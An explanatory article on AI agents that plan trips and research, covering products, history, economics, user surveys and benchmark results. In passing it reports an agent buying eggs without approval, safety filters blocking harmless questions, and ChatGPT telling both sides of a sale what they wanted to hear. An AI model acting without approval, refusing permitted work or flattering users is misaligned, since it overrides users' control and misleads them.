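# AI agents that plan and decide for people: the case for them and the risks of deferring to them

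## What does an AI agent do when it plans a trip or a piece of research?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card. A language model is a program that has learned to write by training on very large amounts of text. Without tools, it can describe Lisbon but cannot check tonight's room prices or reserve a room. People now use agents to plan and book trips, shop, deal with email, and search and summarise research. The agents' makers often present them as able to make the choices as well as run the errands. People can easily underestimate how many choices an ordinary request involves.

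An AI agent works in a loop. The model receives the user's request and a list of tools it may use, then writes either an answer or a command, such as a flight search with an origin, a destination and two dates. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes its answer to the user. Planning a trip can take dozens of turns, and because each turn starts from everything before it, a wrong assumption in the second may still affect the thirtieth.

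### One trip, step by step

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to plan "four days in Lisbon in May, under 1,200 euros". The agent does some of this by looking up facts or calculating. The rest takes judgement, which means deciding what matters in a particular case and how much weight to give it.

The agent has to make a small judgement about what the request means before it can search. The request gives a city, a length, a month and a spending limit, but four days may mean three nights or four, and the 1,200 euros may have to cover meals and museums or only the flight and the hotel.

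The agent next has to consider what the person did not say, such as where they live, how many are going, which days in May suit them, and whether they can manage a fourth-floor room without a lift. These facts are part of the context, which is everything about a user's situation, history and wishes that bears on the choice, whether or not the user has stated it. An agent can ask for missing facts. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* reports that the agent OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025 sometimes requests more details. OpenAI also tells users, in its advice on data safety, to avoid vague, open-ended prompts.

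An agent can also go through the user's records. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026) reports in *砸億元投資 AI Agent 旅遊巨頭推信箱整合工具搶客* that Vayo, a software travel agent from Booking Holdings (the company that owns Booking.com), connects to the traveller's inbox and reads old booking confirmations. An inbox full of cheap hotel bookings could equally belong to someone who likes cheap hotels or someone who was short of money that year. The agent can also guess. Most agents will do some of each, and deciding which gaps to ask the user about and which to fill silently is probably the judgement that affects the result most.

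Then the agent makes a plan. It might choose the flights first and spend what remains on a room, or set aside 400 euros for flights and 800 for everything else. How it splits the budget is a judgement too, because a search capped at 400 euros will leave out a 430-euro flight that would have fit the budget with a cheaper room.

An agent searches mostly by looking up information from airlines and hotels, which it can do in two ways. It can exchange data directly with the seller's software in a fixed format, or it can use the seller's ordinary website as a person would, reading the page, clicking and typing. Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in September 2026, works from a dedicated secure computer with its own browser, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026).

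Whether an agent is planning a trip or doing research, it can find far more than anyone will read. A four-day stay in May can begin on any of 28 days. If each start date has ten flights out, ten flights back and 200 hotels with a free room, there are 28 × 10 × 10 × 200 = 560,000 possible trips. So the agent applies filters, such as direct flights only, hotels with a guest rating above eight, and the first page of results sorted by price. Each filter, however technical it looks, is a judgement about what the traveller cares about, made before anyone has looked at the options.

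Comparing the remaining options takes some arithmetic and a lot of weighing. Suppose two trips are left, both within the limit. The first costs 640 euros, with a flight at dawn and a hotel half an hour from the centre. The second costs 890 euros, with a mid-morning flight and a hotel in the centre. The more expensive trip saves an hour of travel a day, four hours in all, and avoids one bad night's sleep. If the sleep counts for nothing, ranking that trip first means valuing the traveller's holiday time at 62.50 euros an hour or more. The request doesn't include that figure, and the agent doesn't have to calculate it, but any ranking of the two trips implies a judgement about whether the time and sleep are worth the extra 250 euros. The agent then chooses the trip it ranked first.

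Paying comes closest to a pure errand, though it still involves choices, such as whether to pay more for a refundable fare. Muse pays with the user's own card, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the payments company Visa had built its network into ChatGPT, so that an agent could complete a purchase at potentially any merchant that accepts Visa.

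Last, the agent reports back. It has to decide what to mention, which certainly includes the total and perhaps also the fact that the return flight lands after the last train home. Plain errors matter here as well as judgement. Booking.com also backs an assistant called Lola, and 24matins' *Booking.com lance Lola, son assistant IA pour réserver vos voyages* (2026) lists mistaken bookings and inaccurate confirmations among the limits such agents still have. The work may also continue after the report. Vayo keeps watching prices after the booking, and under its terms of service the system or a member of staff may ask the supplier for a better rate on the traveller's behalf.

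### One research question

A research agent is an AI agent that searches for sources, reads them and writes a report with citations. Companies often sell it as "deep research". It runs the same loop as a trip-planning agent but with different tools, and it usually doesn't buy anything. For example, a user might ask it whether a standing desk helps with back pain.

An agent asked whether a standing desk would help a user's back pain starts by choosing search terms. "Standing desk" and "sit-stand workstation" will bring up different studies, and so will "pain" and "discomfort". It then picks which results to open, based on their titles, summaries and any signs of quality. Suppose a trial with 40 office workers found less pain after three months, while a trial with 400 found no difference after a year. The larger trial would usually be better evidence, but it recruited healthy people, and the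 user has had a bad back for ten years. The agent has to decide how much size should count against relevance, and it can't look up the answer.

Finally, the agent decides what to leave out. It has to cut most of what it read for the report to be useful. A careful reader can use the citations to check the claims in the report, but they don't show which studies the agent opened and left out, or which ones its searches missed.

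### Advising, preparing and acting alone

What the user gets to see of all this depends on where the agent stops.

An AI agent may only give advice, which the user can accept or reject before anything happens. KAYAK (2026), a travel search company, launched a feature of this sort, Ask AI, in April. The traveller types into a chat while a list of flights, hotels and rental cars updates beside it. The system can suggest a flight, but the traveller still sees the others.

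An agent may instead prepare the whole action, then stop at an approval step, where it asks the user to confirm before it acts. Muse fills in forms and makes bookings but needs approval to send an email or complete a transaction, according to iClarified's *Meta Launches Muse, a Personal AI Agent That Handles Everyday Tasks* (2026). ChatGPT's agent also asks permission before what OpenAI calls "actions of consequence", and it refuses to make bank transfers.

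A user's approval can cover one action or several. Glenn Fogel, the chief executive of Booking Holdings, described a future assistant to Fortune (2026) that notices a flight probably won't reach Aspen and suggests driving instead. After a single "yes" from the traveller, the assistant would rebook the trip, get a refund for the cancelled leg and order the rental car.

An agent can also act alone. The travel news company Skift says Instinct, a text-message agent that has just raised $250 million from investors, can book and rebook trips "without a single manual step". Sometimes an agent acts alone when nobody meant it to. AARP, the American organisation for older people, recounts an early case that the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler publicised, in which Operator, a previous OpenAI agent, "went rogue" and spent $31 on a dozen eggs.

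A single product can use different arrangements for different actions. Muse browses on its own and keeps working after the user closes the app, but it asks before it pays. By then, it has already interpreted the request, filtered the options and ranked them.

That is why delegation differs from advice. A user who delegates a task lets the agent make choices and act on them. Someone who gets a recommendation with a list of options can notice that the mid-morning flight costs only 20 euros more than the one at dawn and choose it instead, but someone who delegates may never learn that the mid-morning flight existed. An approval step helps less than one might expect, because it usually shows only one trip and its price. The traveller can tell whether that trip is acceptable, but has almost no information for judging whether it is better than the other 559,999.

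People can also over-rely on a machine that only gives advice, by following its wrong recommendations. One cause, which experimenters have studied for decades, is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, even correct evidence that contradicts it. When the advice comes as a list, the contradicting evidence is at least on the screen. Users who delegate the decision to avoid searching would have to search for that evidence themselves.

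### What the products do in late 2026

Products differ a good deal in how much of a booking they handle, and they generally do more for hotels than for flights. Google's AI Mode, the chat version of its search engine, now takes hotel bookings in the United States. In *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search*, Byers (2026) explains for Google that the user asks for help with the booking, picks a room type, reviews details such as the cancellation policy and pays through Google Pay. The hotel or booking site remains the seller and handles any complaints. For flights, AI Mode shows prices from more than 300 airlines and travel sites, then sends the user to one of them to buy. PPC Land notes that Google has given no date for changing this.

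OpenAI has gone back and forth on whether ChatGPT should handle purchases itself. In September 2025 it introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy inside ChatGPT, and in March 2026 it confirmed that it was steering purchases to sellers' websites or to their apps within ChatGPT, according to Hospitality Net's *OpenAI’s Commerce Repositioning*. Travel companies with such apps include Expedia, Booking.com, Skyscanner and the hotel group Accor, PhocusWire reports. Three months after confirming that change, OpenAI moved in the other direction with the Visa arrangement, towards an agent that can pay almost anywhere.

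The newest agents try to book the trip as well as plan it. Lola books trips, concert tickets and restaurants, according to *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026). Vayo (2026) announced in November, a month after its launch, that it could now book every part of a trip. It does this through direct connections or by operating the supplier's website, and where a supplier doesn't let outsiders book, it sends the traveller to the supplier's own site to pay, as described in *Booking.com母公司推AI訂位功能 連競爭對手商品都能代訂* (商傳媒, 2026). *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026) reports that United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking for its customers. Airbnb plans to launch its own agent in 2027, according to *Airbnb is threatening to launch an AI travel agent next year* (Moon, 2026).

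Few travellers have yet handed over a whole trip to an agent. Vayo is open by invitation only in the United States, with a public launch due in the first half of 2027, and Muse has also started there. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) described Muse at its launch as one of the first mass-market agents from a major technology company, and said agents were popular with programmers but not yet widely used. In August 2026, AI tools of all kinds still accounted for less than 1% of the room nights travellers booked, according to 商傳媒.

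## Why are agents sold as a substitute for the user's own judgement?

Companies that sell AI agents promise that the agents will save users effort by searching, filling in forms and paying. They also promise that the agents will choose well, finding the best hotel or the right car. Companies often make both promises in the same sentence, but they are separate claims, because a user can trust an agent to book a hotel without trusting it to choose one.

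### What the launch pages promise

OpenAI's first pitch, in *Introducing Operator* (2025), was mostly that its web-browsing agent would save users effort. The company said Operator could take over "repetitive browser tasks" such as filling in forms and ordering groceries. Users could store preferences, for example about airlines on Booking.com, and run several jobs at once. OpenAI trained Operator to decline tasks that called for high-stakes decisions, such as deciding on a job application, and warned that the agent "may make mistakes".

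Six months later, OpenAI made a bigger promise. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) told users they could "effortlessly plan and book travel itineraries" and "design and book entire dinner parties". Designing a dinner party is mostly making decisions, so some of the effort saved is the effort of deciding. As evidence, OpenAI reported that the model scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of locating hard-to-find information on the web, and beat its predecessor on WebArena, a test of completing tasks on websites. Neither test measures whether a trip suited the person who took it. OpenAI assured users that they were "always in control" and added that the agent "can still make mistakes". OpenAI has since marked the page as outdated.

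The boldest claims about judgement came with research agents. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI promised reports "at the level of a research analyst" in tens of minutes, and offered shoppers "hyper-personalized recommendations" on cars, appliances and furniture. It also warned that deep research could invent facts, might struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was. Telling a good source from a rumour is a large part of an analyst's job, so the warning undermines much of the promise. OpenAI called the result a "verified answer" but also said the citations made it easy to verify, so it is unclear whether the agent or the user is supposed to do the checking. In February 2026 it began letting users restrict searches to sites they trust, which returns the judgement about sources to them.

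Google launched its own research agent, Gemini Deep Research, in December 2024. Google also promised that it would save hours, but users had to revise or approve a research plan before the search began. Google goes further in its travel pitch, where Byers writes that AI Mode can find "the best recommendations across the web" and "craft the perfect itinerary". Its claim for Canvas, the planning panel inside AI Mode, is more modest because it leaves the research to the user. Google says Canvas can turn the user's "scattered research into a cohesive travel plan".

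Travel companies tend to make broad promises. According to Skift, an early page for Lola offered "Better rates, better options, better everything. Just ask." Anyone can compare rates, but "better options" is a claim to choose well, which depends on who is travelling. Booking.com uses a friendlier term for its tools in *Booking.com Debuts Agentic AI Innovations*, calling them an "AI powered companion". Glenn Fogel, the chief executive of its parent company, has said AI will bring back the personal service people once got from a human travel agent, according to Washington AI Network's *Booking Holdings CEO Glenn Fogel Talks AI and the Future of Travel* (2026).

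Fogel also gave a clear warning to an audience in June: "You still cannot just be out of the loop" (Lake, 2026, *Stranded on a Denver tarmac, Booking.com's CEO envisions the AI*). In Fortune's *Booking Holdings CEO on why AI still requires human "vigilance"* (2026), he says the biggest risk will come when people get used to AI and stop paying attention to what it produces. His concern is reasonable. 24matins repeats a law firm's example of an AI concierge that booked a non-refundable hotel in Naples, Florida, for a traveller going to Naples, Italy.

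A user who glances at the confirmation would notice a hotel booked in the wrong Naples, but not a poor choice of hotel. Comparing options takes up much of the time in planning a trip, so an agent that leaves the comparing to the user can save them only the typing. This is probably the main reason sellers who promise to save users effort so often end up promising to choose well for them too.

### An idea from before the web

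Apple presented the idea in *Knowledge Navigator*, a short film it made in 1987 for a speech by its chief executive, John Sculley. In the film, a professor talks to a software assistant that appears as a man in a bow tie on the screen of a folding tablet. The assistant goes through the professor's messages and appointments, finds recent articles for a lecture on deforestation, and puts through a call to a colleague. Actors played both parts, and no such program existed. In the script, the assistant always found the right article, so the audience had no reason to ask how the professor would have spotted a wrong one.

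In *Agents That Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained how to build agents that learn by watching the user. An email agent records each message and what the user did with it, such as deleting or filing it. When a new message arrives, the agent finds the most similar past messages, predicts what the user will do, and calculates a confidence level for the prediction. The user sets two confidence thresholds, one for making suggestions and a higher one for acting. If these are 0.5 and 0.9, the agent acts at 0.95 and reports afterwards, only makes a suggestion at 0.7, and leaves the message alone at 0.3. Maes expected trust to grow as the user saw the predictions come true.

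Maes's approval steps depended on how well the agent could predict the particular user. This is more careful than the arrangement in most current products, where approval generally depends on the type of action, such as a payment.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, thought building such agents was a mistake. In *Agents of Alienation* (1995), he argued that an agent works from an oversimplified picture of its user, and that people who rely on it will come to see an oversimplified picture of the world. They will also simplify their own wishes to suit the program, then credit it with understanding them. He predicted that advertisers would turn from persuading people to influencing their agents, which researchers have since tested in experiments. The objection about oversimplification also applies to human assistants, who work from a simplified picture of their boss. It is strongest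 when the user can't see or correct that picture.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, favored an alternative called direct manipulation, in which the user works on visible objects and sees the result at once. In HomeFinder, one of his group's systems, houses for sale appeared as dots on a map of Washington, and dots vanished or came back as the user dragged sliders for price and distance. He debated Maes at two conferences in 1997, and the magazine *interactions* published the exchange as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Shneiderman argued that people want to predict what a system will do, feel in control of it and take responsibility for the result. Maes replied that there was too much information, changing too fast, for untrained people to handle every item themselves. She didn't want to abolish direct manipulation, and she agreed that an agent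 needs an interface its user can understand and control.

They disagreed partly about how well people know what they want. Sliders suit a traveller who knows that the hotel must cost under 120 euros and be within a kilometre of the centre. That traveller could narrow down the 560,000 possible trips to Lisbon in a minute or two. Someone who doesn't know where to set the sliders gets less from them, and an agent might do better by looking at their past trips. Both might have accepted a product like KAYAK's Ask AI, which puts a chat beside a live list of flights.

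In *AI is about to completely change how you use computers* (2023), Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, described agents that would do much more. He predicted that within five years people would tell their computers, in everyday language, what they wanted to do. For a trip, he wrote, an ordinary travel bot would find hotels within the budget, but an agent would suggest where to go, based on whether its user liked new places or kept going back to old ones. It would also book restaurants the user would enjoy. Maes's email agent predicted a decision the user was about to make anyway, whereas the agent Gates described proposes a destination the user may never have thought of, so there may be no past decision to compare it with.

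### Why the demonstration is usually a trip

Travel was a stock example long before Gates. In 1977 Daniel Bobrow and colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto described GUS, a program that played a travel agent for a client who wanted a simple return trip to one city in California. Academics still use travel as an example. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, a survey by Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), opens with an imaginary woman whose agent has moved her to a cheaper flight to her sister's wedding before she finishes her coffee.

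There are good practical reasons to demonstrate an agent by having it book a trip. Airlines began moving their reservations onto computers in the 1960s, so software has long had booking systems to query. A trip takes many small steps with several sellers, and nearly everyone in the audience has found that tedious. It also ends with a booking reference, which shows that the agent did something. The reference doesn't show that the hotel was a good choice, and the audience can't find that out during the demonstration.

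### The case for handing over the search

The economic argument starts with Ronald Coase, who pointed out in 1937 that using a market has costs, such as finding a seller, agreeing terms and enforcing them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could reduce these costs dramatically. They treat the user's decision as a trade between the quality of the choice and the effort it takes. On that view, someone can sensibly accept a slightly worse hotel in exchange for a free evening. They also warn that sellers may make prices harder to compare, and that markets may become congested once sending an enquiry takes no effort. They say it is still an empirical question whether people will be better off overall.

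An older model helps estimate the size of the gain. In *The Economics of Information* (1961), the economist George Stigler reasoned that a buyer should keep collecting prices until the expected saving from one more falls below the cost of getting it. Suppose that identical hotel rooms in Lisbon cost between 80 and 160 euros a night, with every price in between equally likely. The lowest of *n* prices averages 80 + 80/(*n* + 1) euros. Over three nights, checking the *n*th price saves an average of 240/(*n*(*n* + 1)) euros.

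If each check takes the traveller ten minutes, and they value their time at 12 euros an hour, each check costs them 2 euros of time and they should stop after ten. By then they have spent 100 minutes and will pay about 87 euros a night. An agent that can check a price for one cent should check 154 prices, and the traveller will then pay about 80.50 euros a night. Counting both time and money, the traveller gains about 39 euros by using the agent, roughly half from the cheaper room and half from the time saved.

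That is a good return for typing one sentence, but the calculation assumes that the rooms are identical. If one room is quieter and another is nearer the river, the cheapest may not be the best, and the agent needs information about how much this traveller values quiet. The argument from search costs is therefore much stronger support for the promise to save effort than for the promise to choose well.

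Sometimes information matters more than taste. Fogel wanted a warning about his flight to Aspen, and a machine may well be better than a passenger at forecasting that from weather and flight records. Whether he would then have disliked a four-hour drive more than a shuttle is a question of taste.

Defenders of agents can also appeal to choice overload, the idea that too many options make people choose badly or give up. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper made it famous in *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000). They set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop, with 24 jams at some times and 6 at others. The larger display attracted 60% of passing shoppers, and the smaller one 40%. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. If people generally behave this way, an agent that narrows thousands of possible trips to three helps them.

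*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined the results of 50 experiments and found that extra options had an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between experiments. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) explained many of those differences. Extra options do harm when the options are complicated, the decision is difficult, or people are unsure what they prefer, and it also matters whether people mean to choose or are only browsing. Planning a trip often meets several of these conditions, so the argument still applies in a narrower form. But travellers who are unsure what they prefer also give an agent very little information, so the people whom long lists harm most may be the hardest to choose for.

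People have long let others arrange their holidays. Thomas Cook began organising excursions in 1841, and customers have since left the choice of hotel to travel agents without anyone thinking them foolish. The comparison helps the case for AI agents up to a point, but a human agent can ask follow-up questions, remembers last year's complaints, and has a reputation to lose. Lake reports that Ryan Serhant, an estate agent who shared the stage with Fogel, said a client can sue a broker in a way they can't sue a chatbot. Serhant also described a 50-million-dollar penthouse sale in which the buyer asked ChatGPT whether the price was too high, the seller asked whether it was too low, and ChatGPT's answers supported both of them. Serhant lives on commissions, so he isn't neutral, but his story illustrates the risk of asking a machine leading questions.

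The main case for using agents in research is that they save time. In OpenAI's own test, experts in various fields judged that deep research had automated several hours of difficult manual investigation. A company's test of its own product is weak evidence, but an agent that reads hundreds of sources in half an hour could plausibly save a person a lot of reading. The user still has to check the report, and if reports become quick to produce, checking them may become the slow part of the work.

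### What the sellers gain

Companies want agents to make the choice as well as carry it out, in large part because of money. Users who only take advice can still buy somewhere else, but when they delegate, the agent chooses where to buy.

Travel platforms make their money from purchases. Transaction fees on online bookings bring in most of Booking Holdings' revenue and profits, according to Morningstar's *Booking Holdings Inc*, and the company took in 7.4 billion dollars in the second quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). PYMNTS's *AI Can Plan the Trip but Booking Holdings Wants the Transaction* quotes the company's management calling payments the "glue" between its travel products, partly because handling them brings in extra profit. Fogel wants the relationship with a customer to begin when they start thinking about a trip and to last until they get home. The 100 million dollars that Booking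 Holdings (2026) plans to invest in Vayo looks like a small amount to spend on protecting its booking income.

A travel platform can offer its own agent to guard against the risk that somebody else's will come between it and the traveller. 24matins reports that some travel companies' shares fell when Meta launched Muse because investors feared that such agents would bypass specialist sites. Joining a rival's agent doesn't remove the risk. For Skift's *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), journalists connected the Booking.com, Expedia and Viator apps to ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first reply was that it couldn't use them, though all three worked after more prompting. Anthropic's assistant, Claude, handled such apps better. A travel site has few remedies if the chatbot never opens its app. United Airlines' ban on booking by AI agents may reflect the same worry about losing direct contact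 with customers.

Makers of general-purpose agents have their own reasons to want sales to happen inside their products. When OpenAI launched Operator, it told businesses that agents would suit those that "desire higher rates of conversion". The conversion rate is the share of visitors who end up buying, so a shopper who gives up after comparing 12 sofas lowers it, even if giving up was the right decision. OpenAI's launch partners included OpenTable and Priceline, both owned by Booking Holdings.

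Advertising also gives companies a reason to sell agents this way. Google earns most of its revenue from advertising, and companies will pay a lot to appear where people make decisions. If an agent decides for them, the valuable place to appear is the agent's shortlist. How much payment changes what agents recommend is a question for experiments.

Consultancies now pitch agents to retailers. McKinsey (2025) forecast in *The agentic commerce opportunity* that agents could handle up to $1 trillion of American retail sales by 2030, though this is better evidence of sellers' hopes than of shoppers' future behaviour.

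### What people say they want

About 89% of travellers intend to use AI, but only 6% fully trust it, according to トラベルボイス's *ブッキング・ドットコム本社でAI戦略を聞いてきた* (2026). Intending to use AI could mean anything from asking it about the weather to giving it a credit card, so the figures don't show how much of the choice people want to leave to it.

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life, and each person rated one randomly chosen task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

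People wanted the most automation for travel, with an average score of 2.40, followed by communication at 2.37. They wanted the least for mental health and emotional support, at 1.51. For their travel task, 10.4% wanted no automation and 21.1% wanted to hand over all of it. The other 68.5% wanted something in between, even though the question had asked them to imagine an AI that could do the whole task. They may still have doubted that it would do the task well. People who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, by about half a point on the scale for each extra point of trust. Those who worried that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted slightly less.

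People who wanted at least some automation also described in their own words how the AI should do it, and what they described was much closer to an assistant than to a substitute. Across all nine areas, people asked for help, suggestions or collaboration in 66% of the usable answers and asked the AI to carry out the task in 48%, with about a quarter asking for both. One participant wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

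The travel result needs care because only one of the five travel tasks was booking flights, hotels and transport. The others were tracking lost luggage, writing a packing list, planning a commute and finding a restaurant. On average, fewer than 60 people rated each task, so the survey can't show how many would hand over a whole holiday. Its respondents were also probably keener on AI than most people. About 62% had a positive attitude to it, and 88% considered themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it. A more typical group might well want to delegate less.

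They didn't want to pay much either. The median one-time price they offered for automating a travel task was 5 dollars, tied with mental health for the lowest, compared with 15 dollars for support at work. The median for a monthly subscription to a travel service was 3 dollars. These figures probably understate what a well-planned holiday is worth to them, because some travel tasks, such as writing a packing list, are worth little, and people are used to searching for flights for free. But they do suggest that subscriptions will be hard to sell. Lola's cheaper paid plan costs 5 dollars a month with a 12-month commitment, or 60 dollars a year. If a hotel pays 15% commission on a single 400-dollar stay, the platform earns the same 60 dollars at once, through a charge the traveller doesn't see.

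## How good are the choices agents make?

Researchers test trip-planning agents mainly on whether their plans would work, because a computer can check details such as whether a hotel has a free room on 12 May. It is much harder to check whether the hotel was right for the traveller, so the published scores are better evidence about whether plans are feasible than about whether the choices are good.

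### Plans that meet every condition

In 2024 Jian Xie and colleagues published TravelPlanner, a set of 1,225 trip requests that became the best-known early test. For each request, the agent searches six travel databases and writes a plan covering several days. A program then checks the plan against two sets of rules. Stated constraints, such as a total budget or a room that allows pets, come from the request. Common-sense constraints apply to any trip and include having a bed every night and not eating at the same restaurant twice.

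The same plans can get very different scores depending on how researchers count mistakes. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) defines the micro pass rate as the proportion of constraints satisfied across all plans, and the final pass rate as the proportion of plans that satisfy every constraint. If an agent writes ten plans with ten constraints each and breaks one constraint in each of six plans, its micro pass rate is 94% but its final pass rate is 40%. The final pass rate matters more to a traveller, because one mistake can send them to the wrong airport.

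The best agent on TravelPlanner in 2024 used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and had a final pass rate of 0.6%. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *TREK* that later systems score far higher by adding a solver, which is ordinary software that searches methodically for a combination that meets every condition. The language model only has to translate the request into conditions the solver can read.

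Newer tests are harder. *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from the Qwen AI team at the Chinese company Alibaba, has agents plan trips minute by minute, and a single mistake, such as visiting a museum on a day it is closed, fails the whole plan. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the test's leaderboard, with 61.5% of its trips completely right. GPT-5.2 averaged slightly higher on the separate checks, with 85.8 points against 83.2, but got only 35.0% of its trips completely right, probably because its mistakes were spread over more of them. The previous version of Claude Opus had scored 22.7%, so such results go out of date quickly.

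Qi and colleagues built an especially strict test. They invented a travel database covering 375 cities, with 212,530 flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars, so they could calculate exactly which plans would work. They deliberately made 267 of their 800 requests impossible, for example by setting the budget below the price of the cheapest trip. For each of the other 533, they wrote a plan that gets full marks, which proves the request has a solution but doesn't show how often a person starting from scratch would find one.

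GPT-5.6 was the best of the 15 models. It turned down 97.0% of the impossible requests for the right reason, but got only 46.2% of the solvable ones completely right, compared with 6.6% for the median model. Every flight, hotel and attraction was real in 94.9% of its plans. It lost most of its marks on needs the traveller hadn't stated, missing at least one in 53.7% of the trips that had any.

The best products can probably do better now than these results suggest. Qi and colleagues limited each agent to 15 calls to the travel database, and they couldn't test Claude because it wasn't available where they worked. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. *MobilePA-Bench* (2026) tested some newer models in August on a wider range of phone-assistant tasks. The best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 76.9%, and nine of the 14 models scored below 70%. Not all of those tasks involve travel, so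 the scores don't measure how much trip planning has improved, but they suggest that recent models still fail a sizable share of errands.

An agent with a perfect score might still choose badly, because the score only checks whether a trip meets the conditions. If 5,000 of the 560,000 possible trips to Lisbon meet every condition, all 5,000 pass, including one with a dawn flight and a hotel beside the motorway. *Trip+* (2026) tries to measure more than feasibility by having a language model act out the trip minute by minute and rate how tired, rushed or rained on the traveller would be. It found that agents often did poorly on the traveller's experience and on matching the traveller's profile. But these ratings of experience are a language model's guesses about how a person would feel.

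DeepPlanning's shopping tasks come closer to testing the choice itself, because each task has a best answer. The agent has to buy everything on a list at the lowest total price, using coupons that combine in complicated ways. Google's Gemini 3 Flash found the right basket in 61.6% of tasks, more than any other model on the leaderboard, but it planned only 5.9% of trips correctly. Its shopping results therefore gave little reason to trust it with a holiday.

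### Small error rates over many steps

Someone who uses an agent every week needs it to be right nearly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of reliability with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

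GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering correctly 97.8% of the time on a single try. It would get all 16 answers right for 92.4% of the groups. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on a single try but only 63.0% for whole groups, partly because safety filters blocked some harmless questions. The gap between the two models grew from 6.6 percentage points on a single try to 29.4 points when all 16 answers had to be right.

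These figures overstate how often models make mistakes on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People working alone with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try. The models had no tools and gave one answer at a time, whereas an agent works through a long series of steps.

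An agent has more chances to fail when a task has more steps. If a task takes *n* steps, and each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A ten-step task succeeds about 74% of the time if each step is 97% reliable, and about 95% of the time if each is 99.5% reliable. For a trip that takes 30 steps to arrange, the figures are about 40% and 86%. A small improvement in each step can therefore turn an agent that often fails into one that usually works.

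The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which isn't quite true. If every mistake fell on the same 3% of trips, perhaps those to cities with two airports, the other 97% would go well however many steps they took. On the questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, however, mistakes were close to independent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon would have got 77.4% of the groups right if its failures on the four variants had been unrelated, and it got 80.5%. The steps of a booking depend on each other more than separate questions do, so an agent's mistakes may cluster more. Some mistakes, such as a wrong closing time for a café, also matter much less than others.

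An agent can make success more likely by checking its own work. Suppose it checks each step, catches 80% of its mistakes, and redoes those steps once with the same 97% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.97 + (0.03 × 0.8 × 0.97), or about 99.3%, and all ten succeed about 93% of the time, compared with 74% without checking. If the agent catches only 20% of its mistakes, all ten succeed only 78% of the time.

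How many mistakes an agent catches by checking its work depends largely on whether the check brings in new information. An agent that asks the airline's system again about a flight number can discover that it misread the date. An agent that has confused Naples in Florida with Naples in Italy can reread its plan several times and find nothing wrong, because the plan is consistent. Similarly, repeating a question can reveal an inconsistent answer, but not one that is wrong every time. Kelly and colleagues traced about half of the lost reliability to questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half to questions that it sometimes got right.

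Giving a model more time to reason helps with some tasks much more than others. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on arithmetic and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about images. About 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading images. This could matter for agents that operate websites from screenshots, though a booking form is usually easier to read than a photograph.

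An agent may also have a good way to check its work and still not benefit from it. Qi and colleagues gave every agent a free tool that calculated travel times by the same rule they used for scoring. In 13.3% of trips, GPT-5.6 still planned journeys that the traveller couldn't make in time.

### Travellers sent to places that don't exist

News stories about AI and travel are mostly about invented places. In *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, Ralphs (2026) reported for CNN on a tour company's blog post that recommended Weldborough Hot Springs, a "tranquil haven" in the forests of northeast Tasmania. The town of Weldborough exists but has no hot springs. The company's owner told Euronews (2026) that an outside marketing firm had used AI to write the posts, and that some went online by mistake while he was abroad.

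Tourists read about those hot springs on a web page, without asking a chatbot. An agent searching for hot springs in Tasmania could have found the same page, repeated the mistake and cited a real tour company as its source, so checking that the source existed wouldn't have caught the error.

The BBC reported a case from Peru in 2025 in which two tourists set off to find the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay", which doesn't exist. They had spent 160 dollars on the attempt, according to LADbible's *Warning issued after tourists keep turning up at landmark that doesn't exist*. LADbible also repeats a Euronews story about a couple who asked ChatGPT to plan a romantic mountain hike in Japan. ChatGPT gave them the wrong hours for the ropeway down, and they were stranded in the dark.

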